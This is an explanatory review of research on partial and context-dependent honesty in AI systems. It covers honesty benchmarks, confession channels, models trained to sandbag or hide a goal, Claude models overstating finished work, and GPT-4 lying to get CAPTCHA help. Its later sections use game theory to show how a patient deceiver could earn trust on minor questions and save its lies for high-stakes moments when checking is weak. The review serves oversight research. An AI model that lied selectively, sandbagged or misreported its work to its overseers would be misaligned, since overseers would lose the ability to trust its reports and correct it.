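# Whether partial or context-dependent honesty in AI systems retains strategic value

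## What is partial honesty, and why does it matter which part is missing?

An AI system is honest if it says only what it believes to be true. Researchers study this property mainly in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in agents, which are language models with tools for running code, editing files and working through long tasks alone. The people responsible for an agent seldom watch each step. They use its report to decide whether to accept the work, look into a failure or stop the system. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that a supervisor can have full authority to stop a system and still not know that it needs to be stopped.

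Honesty in AI systems may well be incomplete. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually succeed, or models that tell the truth most of the time or about most things. Whether such partial honesty still helps people control a powerful AI depends a good deal on which part is missing.

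### Honesty, accuracy and lies

Accuracy, meaning whether a belief is correct, is separate from honesty. Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, imagines a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but wrong if it says so, and right but dishonest if it says the Earth is round because that answer scores better on a science quiz. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of lying under pressure, argue that many supposed measures of honesty reward knowledge, so that a better-informed model passes for a more honest one.

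Calling a model dishonest requires knowing what it believes, and it is not obvious that a program believes anything. Ren and colleagues use a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, concedes that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model believes.

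Xiao and colleagues use a hypothetical agent to show how a verdict on honesty can depend on this evidence. The agent runs a set of software tests, one test fails, and the agent reports "All tests passed." The log proves that the report is false, but not that the agent lied, since it may have misread the result. If the agent noted the failed test in its written reasoning just before the report, and that reasoning reflects the model's real judgement, the agent lied. Without the reasoning, Xiao and colleagues would record the verdict as inconclusive. They also excuse a model that invents a reference it believes is real, and a model that claims to be a villager while playing a werewolf in a party game whose rules permit deception.

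A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Many philosophers add the condition that the speaker wants to deceive. The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, leaves this condition out and cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay to support his choice. In the experiment, they wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether readers called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief that it was false mattered most.

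AI researchers also disagree about whether a lie must be meant to be believed. Ren and colleagues require that the model intend its listener to accept the statement. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, do not. By their definition, a model lies if a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and it replies "Toronto", although nobody is fooled. They also count a false answer that the model gives in momentary confusion, as long as it generally knows the right one. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the falsehoods that an overseer could in principle catch with access to the model and no outside knowledge. As a result, the lies counted in such an experiment can include statements that were not attempts to deceive.

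A speaker can also mislead without lying. Sobel defines deception as leading the listener to a worse belief, so a statement that is true but not the whole truth can deceive. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models often stopped early and said they were finished. Their final reports listed at length what they had done and left out what they had skipped. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically said at once that they had not. The author had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but found their output on very hard tasks "extremely misleading". This is one researcher's experience, with unusually hard tasks and models that Anthropic has since replaced. It does show a gap in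 the measurements, because Xiao and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both count only explicit false claims. A model could pass either test perfectly and still mislead its supervisor. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, go further and rule out hidden agendas as well as white lies, though they allow Claude to decline to share information about itself.

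Strategic deception means misleading someone because doing so serves a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates it from accidental error and records opposite trends, with leading models now making fewer accidental false statements while researchers have documented distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty. A false answer can also come from habit, role-play or confusion. Redwood Research, for example, suspects that Claude's overselling is a bundle of habits that training happened to reward, with no coherent plan behind it. Both kinds of false answer may mislead a reader equally on a given occasion, but a system that deceives for a purpose has a reason to choose when it does so.

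### Why some safety plans rest on honesty

Some plans for making advanced AI safe centre on honesty because people will increasingly be unable to check the work themselves. A model may know of a flaw in code too subtle for any reviewer to spot, or have a goal that nobody can observe from outside. If it truthfully reported its conduct and the flaws in its work, people could ask it. Wang and colleagues imagine a "truth serum" that turns any model into an honest version of itself. Developers could question that version before releasing the original, or use its verdicts to help decide which behaviour training rewards. Evans similarly proposes that when an action's consequences are too complex for humans to judge, developers ask the AI what it expects to happen and train on the answer. A model specification printed in *SIGMA* (2026) calls honesty "a structural requirement" for its other safety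 properties, because overseers cannot find and correct errors in a system that deceives them about itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a whole design on honesty in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no stake in what people do with the estimates, and could then screen other AI systems' proposed actions for harm. They use "honest" in a special sense, to mean that the estimates are calibrated and non-strategic, and they expect some of the estimates to be wrong.

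### Three ways of being partly honest

Honesty can fail at random, with the model lying occasionally regardless of the subject or the stakes. Momentary confusion would produce something like this. Any reasonably large sample of such a model's answers gives a fair estimate of how often it lies in the rest.

Honesty can instead depend on the situation. Wang and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the wording was neutral and incorrectly when the user announced a harmful purpose, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. They had blocked the model from refusing, and they leave open whether a false answer is the better response to such a user. They also trained a version of the model to solve mathematics problems at full strength only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, so anyone without the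 password would underestimate its ability. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

A less obvious cue is whether anyone can check the answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about all three. They would also like its best guess about sunshine, which the reports do not include. A system that states what it believes would do as well in this training as one that states whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. The two systems would give the same answers on temperature, rainfall and wind, but they might differ on sunshine, where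 the developers have nothing to compare the answers with. The second system could go wrong without any ill will, because training never gave it a reason to prefer its own belief to the evaluators' likely verdict. This is a problem for the safety plans, for which honesty matters most on questions that people cannot check.

Finally, a model can be honest except on certain topics or in certain channels. Wang and colleagues trained one model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of them. Another model, which they took from earlier work, has a hidden goal of getting high scores from the systems that developers use in training, including by catering to quirks such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate. When asked about its goals, it gives bland assurances of good faith. Neither model has any particular reason to lie about most other subjects.

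Developers can deliberately limit honesty to a marked part of a model's output, an honest-only channel, and train or prompt the model to be honest there whatever it does elsewhere. In OpenAI's version, called confessions, the model follows its main answer with a second output on how far that answer complied with its instructions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training rewards this second output only for honesty, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated. The paper also notes that even if the channel worked, a model might answer every question truthfully and stay silent on matters nobody thought to ask about.

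These kinds can occur together, and an average doesn't show which are present. Wang and colleagues tried to make their models more honest without telling them anything about the specific lies. Across five settings, further training on examples of honest answers raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encourage honesty brought it to 65%. In three settings, the best method reached about 80% or more. On questions about the hidden goal, training alone achieved 36% and prompting alone 10%. Part of that shortfall may be ignorance, since the researchers are unsure how well the model knows its own goal. But this setting is the closest to a real safety audit, and someone who saw only the 65% average would expect too much of the model there.

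### The same average, two different models

In a stylised example, two models each give 10,000 answers and lie in 100 of them. For each model, 100 of the answers are critical cases, where a false answer would do great harm and benefit a deceiver. The random liar lies without regard to the stakes, while the selective liar lies in all 100 critical cases and no others. Average honesty is the share of honest answers across all questions, and critical-case honesty is the share within the critical cases.

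| | Random liar | Selective liar |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in 10,000 answers | 100 | 100 |
| Average honesty | 99% | 99% |
| Lies in the 100 critical cases | 1 (expected) | 100 |
| Critical-case honesty | 99% (expected) | 0% |
| Honesty in the 9,900 ordinary cases | 99% (expected) | 100% |

As the bottom row shows, testers who asked the two models only ordinary questions would find the selective liar flawless and prefer it. Asking more such questions would only make them more confident. Real models may not be this extreme, and a model would have to recognise the critical cases to lie this selectively. But even with a less extreme model, the rarer the critical cases are, the less testers can learn about them from an average.

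For oversight, the most important answers are those an AI gives about itself. An admission is a report that something is wrong with the AI's conduct or work, and an assurance is a report that nothing is. In the software example, "All tests passed" is an assurance, and "one test failed" would have been an admission. Real reports do not always fit neatly into these two categories. Barak and colleagues sort confessions into five groups, including confessions that express uncertainty about the misconduct and others that do not mention it.

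An AI's miss rate is the share of cases with a real fault in which it gives an assurance, and its false-admission rate is the share of cases without a fault in which it reports one. Both rates mix dishonesty with honest error, because an agent that overlooks a failed test gives the same assurance as one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most of the errors in confessions to honest confusion. Like average honesty, a miss rate measured on everyday faults may not carry over to critical cases. The random liar would conceal serious faults about as often as trivial ones, while the selective liar might admit every small mistake and conceal every serious one.

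People may use an AI's admission as a lead to investigate, its assurance as grounds for releasing a system, or its judgement of its own work to guide its training. Which of these uses still work under each kind of partial honesty?

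## Why might an AI lie mainly when the stakes are high?

The selective liar in the table is an extreme case, but there are three reasons to expect real systems to behave somewhat like it. A model with its own goal gains most from lying when much depends on the answer. Training removes only the lies that graders notice. Pressures to lie, such as a threatened goal or an expected punishment, also tend to be stronger when more is at risk. People often treat these as one argument, but each depends on a different assumption about the model and requires a different remedy.

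### A liar with more to gain

A model that lies for a purpose takes a risk, because people who catch it may retrain it, restrict it or stop believing it. Suppose it gains G if a lie succeeds and loses P if someone catches the lie, that the chance of detection is d, and that the model gives a weight h to honesty for its own sake. If it weighs these quantities against each other, it lies when

(1 − d) × G − d × P > h

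Suppose h is 5, P is 100 and d is 5%. If hiding a trivial bug is worth 5 to the model, the left side is 4.75 − 5 = −0.25, which is below h, so the model tells the truth. When hiding a serious flaw is worth 1,000, the left side rises to 950 − 5 = 945, which is above h, and the model lies, even though its scruples and its chance of escaping detection haven't changed. Since most cases resemble the bug, its average honesty stays high.

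The outcome changes if people guard the important cases better. If the chance of detection for the serious flaw rises to 60% and the loss to 2,000, the left side falls to 400 − 1,200, or −800. Lies therefore concentrate in critical cases only if the gain from lying grows faster than the risk. A patient deceiver might also wait until nobody is checking, which lowers d without changing the other values.

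Ren and colleagues looked for this kind of weighing in existing models. They asked models which outcomes they preferred and fitted a numerical utility to the choices, leaving out models whose preferences did not fit one well. Twenty of the outcomes described honest or dishonest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact or falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest acts more highly lied less often on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 on the less favourable way of counting. This suggests that h corresponds to something real in current models and differs between them. However, the study compared different models, so it can't show whether any single model lies more as G rises.

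For the argument to hold, the model must have a goal that outlasts the conversation, recognise which answers affect that goal, and have some idea of its chances of escaping detection. The stakes must also be high for the model itself. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, distinguish these stakes from the stakes for users. Their example is an AI that tries to copy itself out of its developers' control. Developers who noticed would investigate and might train the underlying goal away, so the stakes for that goal are very high. They thought that models in 2025 probably lacked the awareness of their own situation that such reasoning requires. Conversely, a question about a drug dose may be life or death for the patient but irrelevant to a model whose hidden goal is to score well in training.

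### Lies that training leaves behind

A model with no goal at all could also come to lie mainly in certain cases. Developers train a model partly by having people or other programs grade its answers. Graders can penalise a lie if they recognise it, but otherwise it may earn full marks, and training then reinforces it.

In a hypothetical example, an untrained model tends to lie in 1,000 kinds of situation, of which 900 are easy to check and 100 are hard. Graders notice the lie in 95% of the easy situations and 10% of the hard ones, and training removes every lie they notice. The model still lies in 45 easy situations and 90 hard ones. The total has fallen by 86.5%, but hard-to-check situations now make up two thirds of it, up from a tenth.

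The arithmetic assumes that training removes lies one kind at a time. If penalties for lying about test results made the model more honest about everything, it would lie less in hard situations as well as easy ones. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues implies that developers cannot take this for granted. Worse, the penalties could teach a model which lies graders tend to notice.

Another assumption is that the hard-to-check cases are mostly the critical ones. That is plausible for the uses the safety plans address, but the two don't always coincide. Engineers would examine an AI's proposed change to a power grid with great care, while nobody can check, or needs to check, a chatbot's claim about which of two poems it prefers.

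If this is why lies concentrate when the stakes are high, better grading would help directly, but threats of punishment would do little because the model is not calculating the consequences of lying.

### Pressure that rises with the stakes

A model may also lie because of its current situation. A prompt can give it a goal, assign it a role with an interest to protect, or say that telling the truth will have bad consequences. Ren and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be visually impaired to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. The lie served the model's immediate task and can be explained without assuming a longer-term plan.

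The pressure to lie probably grows with the stakes. A press officer has much more reason to lie when the company has poisoned its customers than when it has misprinted a brochure. A model playing a press officer may follow the same pattern because it has learned from human writing how people in that position behave. An agent reporting on its own work could face similar pressure if it expects to be reprimanded for a small error but replaced for a large one.

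High stakes can even give a model a moral reason to lie. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) asks models whether New York City is in the United States and tells them that if they answer "yes", someone will cut the power to a hospital for anywhere from a minute to a week. A model that values human life has more reason to give the wrong answer when the outage is longer.

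This argument requires only that the model responds to pressure and that pressure accompanies high stakes. Of the three arguments, it gives developers the most reason for hope, because they can sometimes remove the pressure. The confessions described earlier remove it during training, since the model isn't penalized for what it admits. That would help less with a model that lies to protect a goal of its own.

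### Falsehoods without a strategy

Stakes may explain less of today's false output than the discussion above suggests. Some of it comes from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues cite evaluations by Perez and colleagues in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences. A sycophantic model might praise a bad poem as readily as a bad business plan, because it is responding to the user's opinion. Other false output comes from models playing a character they have been given, or from models confused by a difficult question. Yuan and colleagues cite recent work by Hägele and colleagues suggesting that safety failures may result more from randomness than from systematic misalignment.

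Training may even have the opposite effect. Developers worry most about answers that could hurt someone, so they have reason to give those cases more attention in training. This could make a model more honest when a question sounds dangerous than when it seems trivial. Tests on ordinary questions would then underestimate the model's honesty in critical cases.

If falsehoods arise mainly in these ways, an average measured on everyday questions is a more useful guide, but still not a safe one, because difficult questions are more likely to confuse a model and critical cases are often difficult. A subtle flaw in a safety-critical program is harder for both the model and its reviewers to see than a missing comma. False assurances could therefore be concentrated in critical cases even if the model isn't being strategic. The remedy would differ, however, since a confused model may improve with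 more time or a clearer question, while a deceptive one has no reason to.

### MASK and the effect of pressure

MASK, the test of lying under pressure mentioned earlier, provides the broadest measurements. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To establish whether the model has a stable belief, Ren and colleagues ask it about the claim three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. In a separate prompt, they put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal. They then use another language model to identify what each answer asserts, and they count a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the belief. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic procedure matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

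In the original results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5%, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. The developers have since replaced all four models. Subtracting these rates from 100% somewhat overstates the models' honesty. It gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of the examples. The examples with neither a lie nor a plainly honest answer were evasions, refusals and cases in which the model had no consistent belief.

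Ignorance does not explain the lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a prompt designed to take it out of its role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the test's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, which the researchers take as confirmation that the test detects lying. The result also fits the role-play explanation fairly well, since a model deceiving for a purpose would have little reason to admit it as soon as the question changed.

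MASK shows convincingly that pressure can make models say what they do not believe, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of stakes. Every example applies pressure, and the researchers deliberately left out inconsequential requests, such as asking a model to say that the Moon is made of cheese, so there is no low-stakes set for comparison. The claims are also verifiable by design, so training had evidently failed to remove many lies that graders could have caught with a web search. Perhaps the graders had rewarded models for doing what the prompt asked. In any case, the models of early 2025 did not fit the view that training leaves only the lies that cannot be checked.

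### Comparing stakes with deception

McKenzie and colleagues mainly studied activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals, as a way to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. In an appendix, they tested whether such conversations also involve more deception. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of prompts from MASK and four other deception tests on a scale from 1 to 10, then calculated how deceptively another model, Llama-3.3-70B, had behaved at each level.

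Deception rose with the stakes in two of the five tests, AI Liar and one in which the model deliberately underperforms on exams. There was no clear relationship in MASK or in a set of role-playing scenarios. Deception fell as the stakes rose in the fifth test, AI Audit, where the model can avoid telling an auditor about a possible rule violation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model became more likely to report a violation as the violation's scope increased. They call the overall relationship between stakes and deception "still very unclear".

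In the MASK result, GPT-4o's stakes ratings rose much more strongly with the presence of pressure than with the lies themselves. This supports the claim that pressure accompanies high stakes, at least as GPT-4o judges them, but gives little support to the claim that more lies follow. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this mismatch may arise because GPT-4o gave some prompts a 9 or 10 when it noticed an attempt to extract a lie. Such a rating would be a second measure of pressure and would hardly measure the stakes.

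A more general problem with the method is that the high-stakes and low-stakes prompts within each test also differ in subject, wording and much else, and any of these differences could produce a correlation or hide one. A cleaner experiment would hold the situation constant and change only what is at stake. Two groups of researchers have since done this, each changing something different.

### Raising the price of honesty

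A critical case, as defined earlier, combines great harm with a profit for the deceiver. Yuan and colleagues varied something close to the profit. They wrote everyday dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option, where honesty led to a loss that they could increase in steps. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. They modified an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, in the same way. The models chose an option either immediately or after writing out their reasoning, and the researchers measured the probability each model gave to each option.

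When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. The more money honesty cost, the less likely they tended to be to choose it, as the researchers show scenario by scenario for Google's Gemma 3 models. The inequality above would lead us to expect this when only the amount of money changes and the choice and options stay the same.

Other results from the experiment don't fit well with the idea that models calculate when to lie. Models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and longer reasoning generally helped more. If they had been working out whether deception was to their advantage, one might have expected more reasoning to lead to more deception. Yuan and colleagues note that people tend to become less honest when given time to deliberate.

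The deceptive answers were also less stable than the honest ones. When the researchers paraphrased a dilemma or had the model reason through it again, deceptive choices often became honest, while honest choices seldom changed. Adding random noise to the model's internal signals during reasoning had a similar effect. The written reasoning also did little to explain the deceptive choices. The researchers gave another model, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B's reasoning without the final decision and asked it to predict the choice. It predicted about 97% of the honest choices correctly but only about 53% of the deceptive ones, barely better than a coin toss. Much of the deception in this experiment looks like an unstable response to a hard question, even though its frequency depends on price.

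A large limitation of the experiment here is that the models were giving advice. Yuan and colleagues chose to measure recommendations because these were easier to control, and they acknowledge that this does not capture what a model would do itself. Some of the advice was also well meant. In one dilemma, a babysitter gives a hungry child from a vegetarian family a chicken sandwich, and the parents find the wrapper. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, partly to shield the child and partly to save a job paying $300 an hour. Recommending a lie like this may be weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers.

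An AI may also be more willing to lie to avoid a loss than to secure a gain of the same size. People often work harder to avoid losing something than to acquire it, and an AI that lies to prevent its own replacement would be avoiding a loss. The dilemmas include both losses and missed gains. The babysitter could lose her job, while a video-game player who reports a bug misses out on prize money. Yuan and colleagues varied how much was at stake but did not compare losses with gains. They do list the positive or negative framing of outcomes among the things that can shift a model's decision.

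### Raising the harm from silence

In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) instead varied how much harm was at stake. They wrote high-stakes and low-stakes versions of 18 basic scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security, which tested honesty, confidentiality and respect for other people's autonomy. They also varied the model's role and whether the text named the profession. The high-stakes and low-stakes versions fell on the same side of any threshold in the relevant professional rules, so the right action was the same in both. Twelve models answered every scenario ten times, and a panel of three models compared the answers with the professional standard.

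Averaged across all three values, the models scored 93.7% in the high-stakes versions and 83.4% in the low-stakes ones. The stakes made little difference for most combinations of model, profession and value, but a very large difference for some.

| Share of appropriate answers | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 8.8% |
| Medical honesty, Command A | 97.4% | 17.9% |
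| Legal honesty, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 19.7% |
| Honesty towards individuals in national security, all models | 93.2% | 56.2% |
| Honesty towards institutions in national security, all models | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| Medical confidentiality, Command A | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B | 30.0% | 92.5% |

These models showed the opposite pattern of honesty from an AI that lies mainly when the stakes are high. Several of them would tell a patient about an omission with serious consequences but not about one that seemed minor, although a doctor's duty of candour covers both. Someone who tested Llama 3.1 70B only on the minor cases would have badly underestimated its honesty in the serious ones.

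The confidentiality results make this finding less reassuring. When the stakes were high, ten of the twelve models did worse at protecting medical information that professional rules required them to keep secret. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute both findings to a tendency to disclose more as a situation appears more severe. The models' honesty in serious cases may therefore come less from a commitment to the truth than from a general rule of speaking up when someone could get hurt. Such a rule might work nearly as well for an AI reporting a dangerous fault in its own work, but it would not help if the AI did not see the fault as dangerous or had a reason to hide it.

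These measurements call for some caution because no practising doctor, lawyer or other professional validated the scenarios, and the three judges were also among the twelve models tested. The judges agreed only moderately with one another, although the overall gap between high and low stakes was 9 to 11 percentage points with each judge. Many of the failures were failures to volunteer information, which are omissions rather than lies in the sense used here.

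The results of the two matched experiments can be reconciled because they concern different stakes. Honesty became less likely when the speaker had more to lose from it, and more likely when silence would hurt the listener more. Both stakes are high when an AI has hidden a serious flaw in its own work, since silence could harm the users and the truth could harm the AI. Neither experiment shows which consideration would have more influence in that case, and the answer could easily differ between models.

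### The missing experiment

None of these studies examined a model with a lasting goal and a real chance to advance it by lying. The raise was for a fictional employee, and the patient's misfortune did not affect the model. The strategic argument concerns a system that has a goal that outlasts the conversation and can further it by lying. Evidence that models without such a motive speak up in emergencies does little to weaken that argument. But these experiments have also provided little support for it so far, and the fragility of the deceptive answers suggests that current models are often doing something simpler.

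A test could start with a model known to have a hidden goal, like one of the models Wang and colleagues used. Researchers would ask it matched questions that differ only in how much a false answer would advance the goal, keeping the harm to users and the chance of detection fixed. They could then vary the chance of detection to see whether the model lies by calculation or out of habit. If it lied more when a lie would advance the goal further, and less when detection was more likely, it would be behaving like the deceiver in the inequality. If it lied wherever checking was difficult, regardless of the gain, training would be the more likely cause.

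The hard part would be making the opportunity real, or at least convincing. A model might tell the truth only because it recognised the test. If the opportunity were real, the researchers would have to let a model they suspect of deception benefit from it.

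## How would a deceiver choose the moment to lie?

In the inequality above, a liar loses a fixed amount P if someone catches it. For a deceiver that deals with the same people repeatedly, much of that loss is the trust it can no longer exploit. A lie today may deprive it of the chance to tell a more profitable one next month. Economists and political scientists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly for human advisers, firms and governments. Their models show when a deceiver would wait, and how little a listener may learn in the meantime.

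### The friend and the enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser. The listener doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They have no binding contract, and the listener can judge the adviser only by whether earlier advice proved true. Some decisions matter more than others.

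An enemy that lied at the first opportunity would do a little damage and lose its influence. If it tells the truth, it helps the listener slightly but can still mislead them later. It therefore acts like a friend while the decisions are minor, then uses its reputation to mislead when a decision is important enough or when few decisions remain. Sobel says that an adviser becomes credible by providing information that is valuable as well as accurate. Correct answers to trivial questions add little to credibility, because an enemy would give them too.

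Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which a board has to fill a post in each of five periods. One candidate is mediocre and worth 0.5 per period for certain. The other is more capable, but the board puts the chance that this candidate is loyal at one third. The capable candidate is worth 1 per period to the board when following the policy it wants, and nothing when following the opposite policy. If there were only one period, the board would choose the mediocre candidate. A disloyal candidate earns 2 per period in the post by behaving well, 3 by betraying the board, and 1 outside the post.

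With five periods, Salonen and Wiberg find an equilibrium (a pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) where the board hires the capable candidate and even a disloyal one behaves well for three periods. In the third period, betrayal would bring the disloyal candidate 3 immediately and 1 in each of the last two periods, a total of 5. Good behaviour brings 2 immediately and an expected 4 afterwards, a total of 6. In the fourth period the two options are worth the same, and the disloyal candidate betrays the board half the time. In the fifth, a disloyal candidate who is still in the post has no later payoffs to lose and always betrays the board.

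The board's estimate of the probability that the candidate is loyal stays at one third through the first three periods, because a disloyal candidate would have behaved the same way. Good conduct raises the estimate only in the fourth period, when the board has reason to fear betrayal, and only to one half.

The board can still expect about 4.2 over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the mediocre candidate, because even a disloyal candidate does useful work for most of that time. An enemy's honesty can therefore be worth having while it lasts. In this example, though, every period matters equally. If the last one mattered far more, a single betrayal could undo everything the board had gained.

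### A deception that works once

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies governments that hold a secret means of surprising an opponent, such as a broken code, a new weapon or a double agent. Using it usually risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether the present occasion is worth that risk. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to keep the resource until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it.

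He illustrates the problem with a dice game in which higher rolls pay more and waiting costs money. A player who acts on any roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six turns it into a $3 loss. A deceiver can therefore wait too long as well as act too soon.

Axelrod also concludes that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large, and that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception. This could happen, for example, if people who have watched a source closely for years, and always found it accurate, stop preparing for it to mislead them.

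*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extended the model to secret flaws in an opponent's software. It describes each flaw by two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that the flaw will still be usable next time if the attacker uses it now, and Persistence is the chance that it will still be usable if the attacker leaves it alone. For a lying adviser, Stealth would be the chance of still being believed after a lie, and Persistence would be the chance of still being in service and trusted after telling the truth.

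Waiting is safer when Persistence is high and less necessary when Stealth is high. Axelrod and Iliev calculate the best threshold for stakes that are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with Stealth at half of Persistence. If Persistence is only 10%, the attacker should strike whatever the stakes. At 80% it should wait for stakes of at least 3, and at 100% for at least 4. With Persistence held at 80%, raising Stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the threshold from 3 to 1. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected its developers to replace it next week would have less reason to wait for an important occasion.

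The best moment also depends on how the stakes are distributed. If they never vary, the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should strike as soon and as often as possible. If a few occasions matter far more than the rest, waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the resource lasts indefinitely unless used, and one use destroys it. If the stakes are spread evenly from 1 to 6, Axelrod and Iliev's formula gives a threshold of 5. If the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the attacker should wait for the 32. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

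Real actors do not always wait as long as is optimal in the model. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics and car makers need. China controlled 97% of world exports of these materials, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that the same threat could not work again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save the export ban for a more serious dispute. An AI that misjudged its future opportunities in this way might reveal itself over something minor. That would help its users, but they could hardly count on it.

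### A threshold for lying

A simplified example illustrates where the threshold comes from. An adviser makes a series of reports. Before each one, it learns how much it would gain from a successful lie, an amount s that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. The listener initially believes the adviser, always finds out after each report whether it was true, and never believes the adviser again after a lie. The adviser values a gain one report later at a fraction d of the same gain now, so d here measures its patience, not the chance of detection as in the earlier inequality.

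Let V be the value to the adviser of an intact reputation before it learns the next s. If it tells the truth, it keeps a reputation worth dV. It should therefore lie only when s is greater than c = dV. The chance that s falls below c is c itself, and in that case the adviser keeps dV, or c. The cases above c add (1 − c²)/2 on average. Together these give

V = (1 − c²)/2 + c² = (1 + c²)/2

Replacing V with c/d turns this into dc² − 2c + d = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

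c = (1 − √(1 − d²))/d

| Patience (d) | Lies only above (c) | Chance of a lie in each report | Average number of reports up to the first lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 13% | 7.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 | 4.4% | 23 |

When the stakes are below c, a friend and an enemy both report truthfully. The listener updates the odds that the adviser is a friend by multiplying them by the probability that a friend would produce the observed record, divided by the probability that an enemy would. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 and an adviser with d = 0.99 makes a thousand truthful reports, all with stakes below 0.87. A friend and an enemy would each be certain to produce this record, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. If the enemy instead lied at random in 1% of its reports, it would produce a thousand truthful reports in a row only about once in 23,000 tries, and the same record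 would raise the odds to more than 200,000 to 1.

A long clean record at low stakes rules out careless liars, which can make the listener more confident than they should be. Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the speaker is a friend, a 10% chance of a careless liar and a 10% chance of a patient one. Once the record rules out the careless liar, the chance of a friend rises to about 89%, but the chance of a patient liar also rises, to about 11%.

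A truthful report above c would be far more informative, and in this simple case it would clear the adviser completely, because an enemy always lies above c. A cleverer enemy might anticipate this and sometimes tell the truth to win complete trust, much as the disloyal candidate sometimes behaves well in the fourth period. Either way, the listener gets this evidence only by relying on the adviser when a lie would do serious harm.

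The table is somewhat reassuring, because even a very patient deceiver lies within a few dozen reports on average. This happens because stakes close to the maximum come up regularly. Suppose instead that an ordinary lie gains at most 1, but one report in a thousand offers a gain of 1,000. Even an adviser with d = 0.9 would then tell the truth in every ordinary case, because the reputation it carries into the next report is worth about 9. The listener would wait about a thousand reports on average for the first lie, which would come on a high-stakes report and be disastrous.

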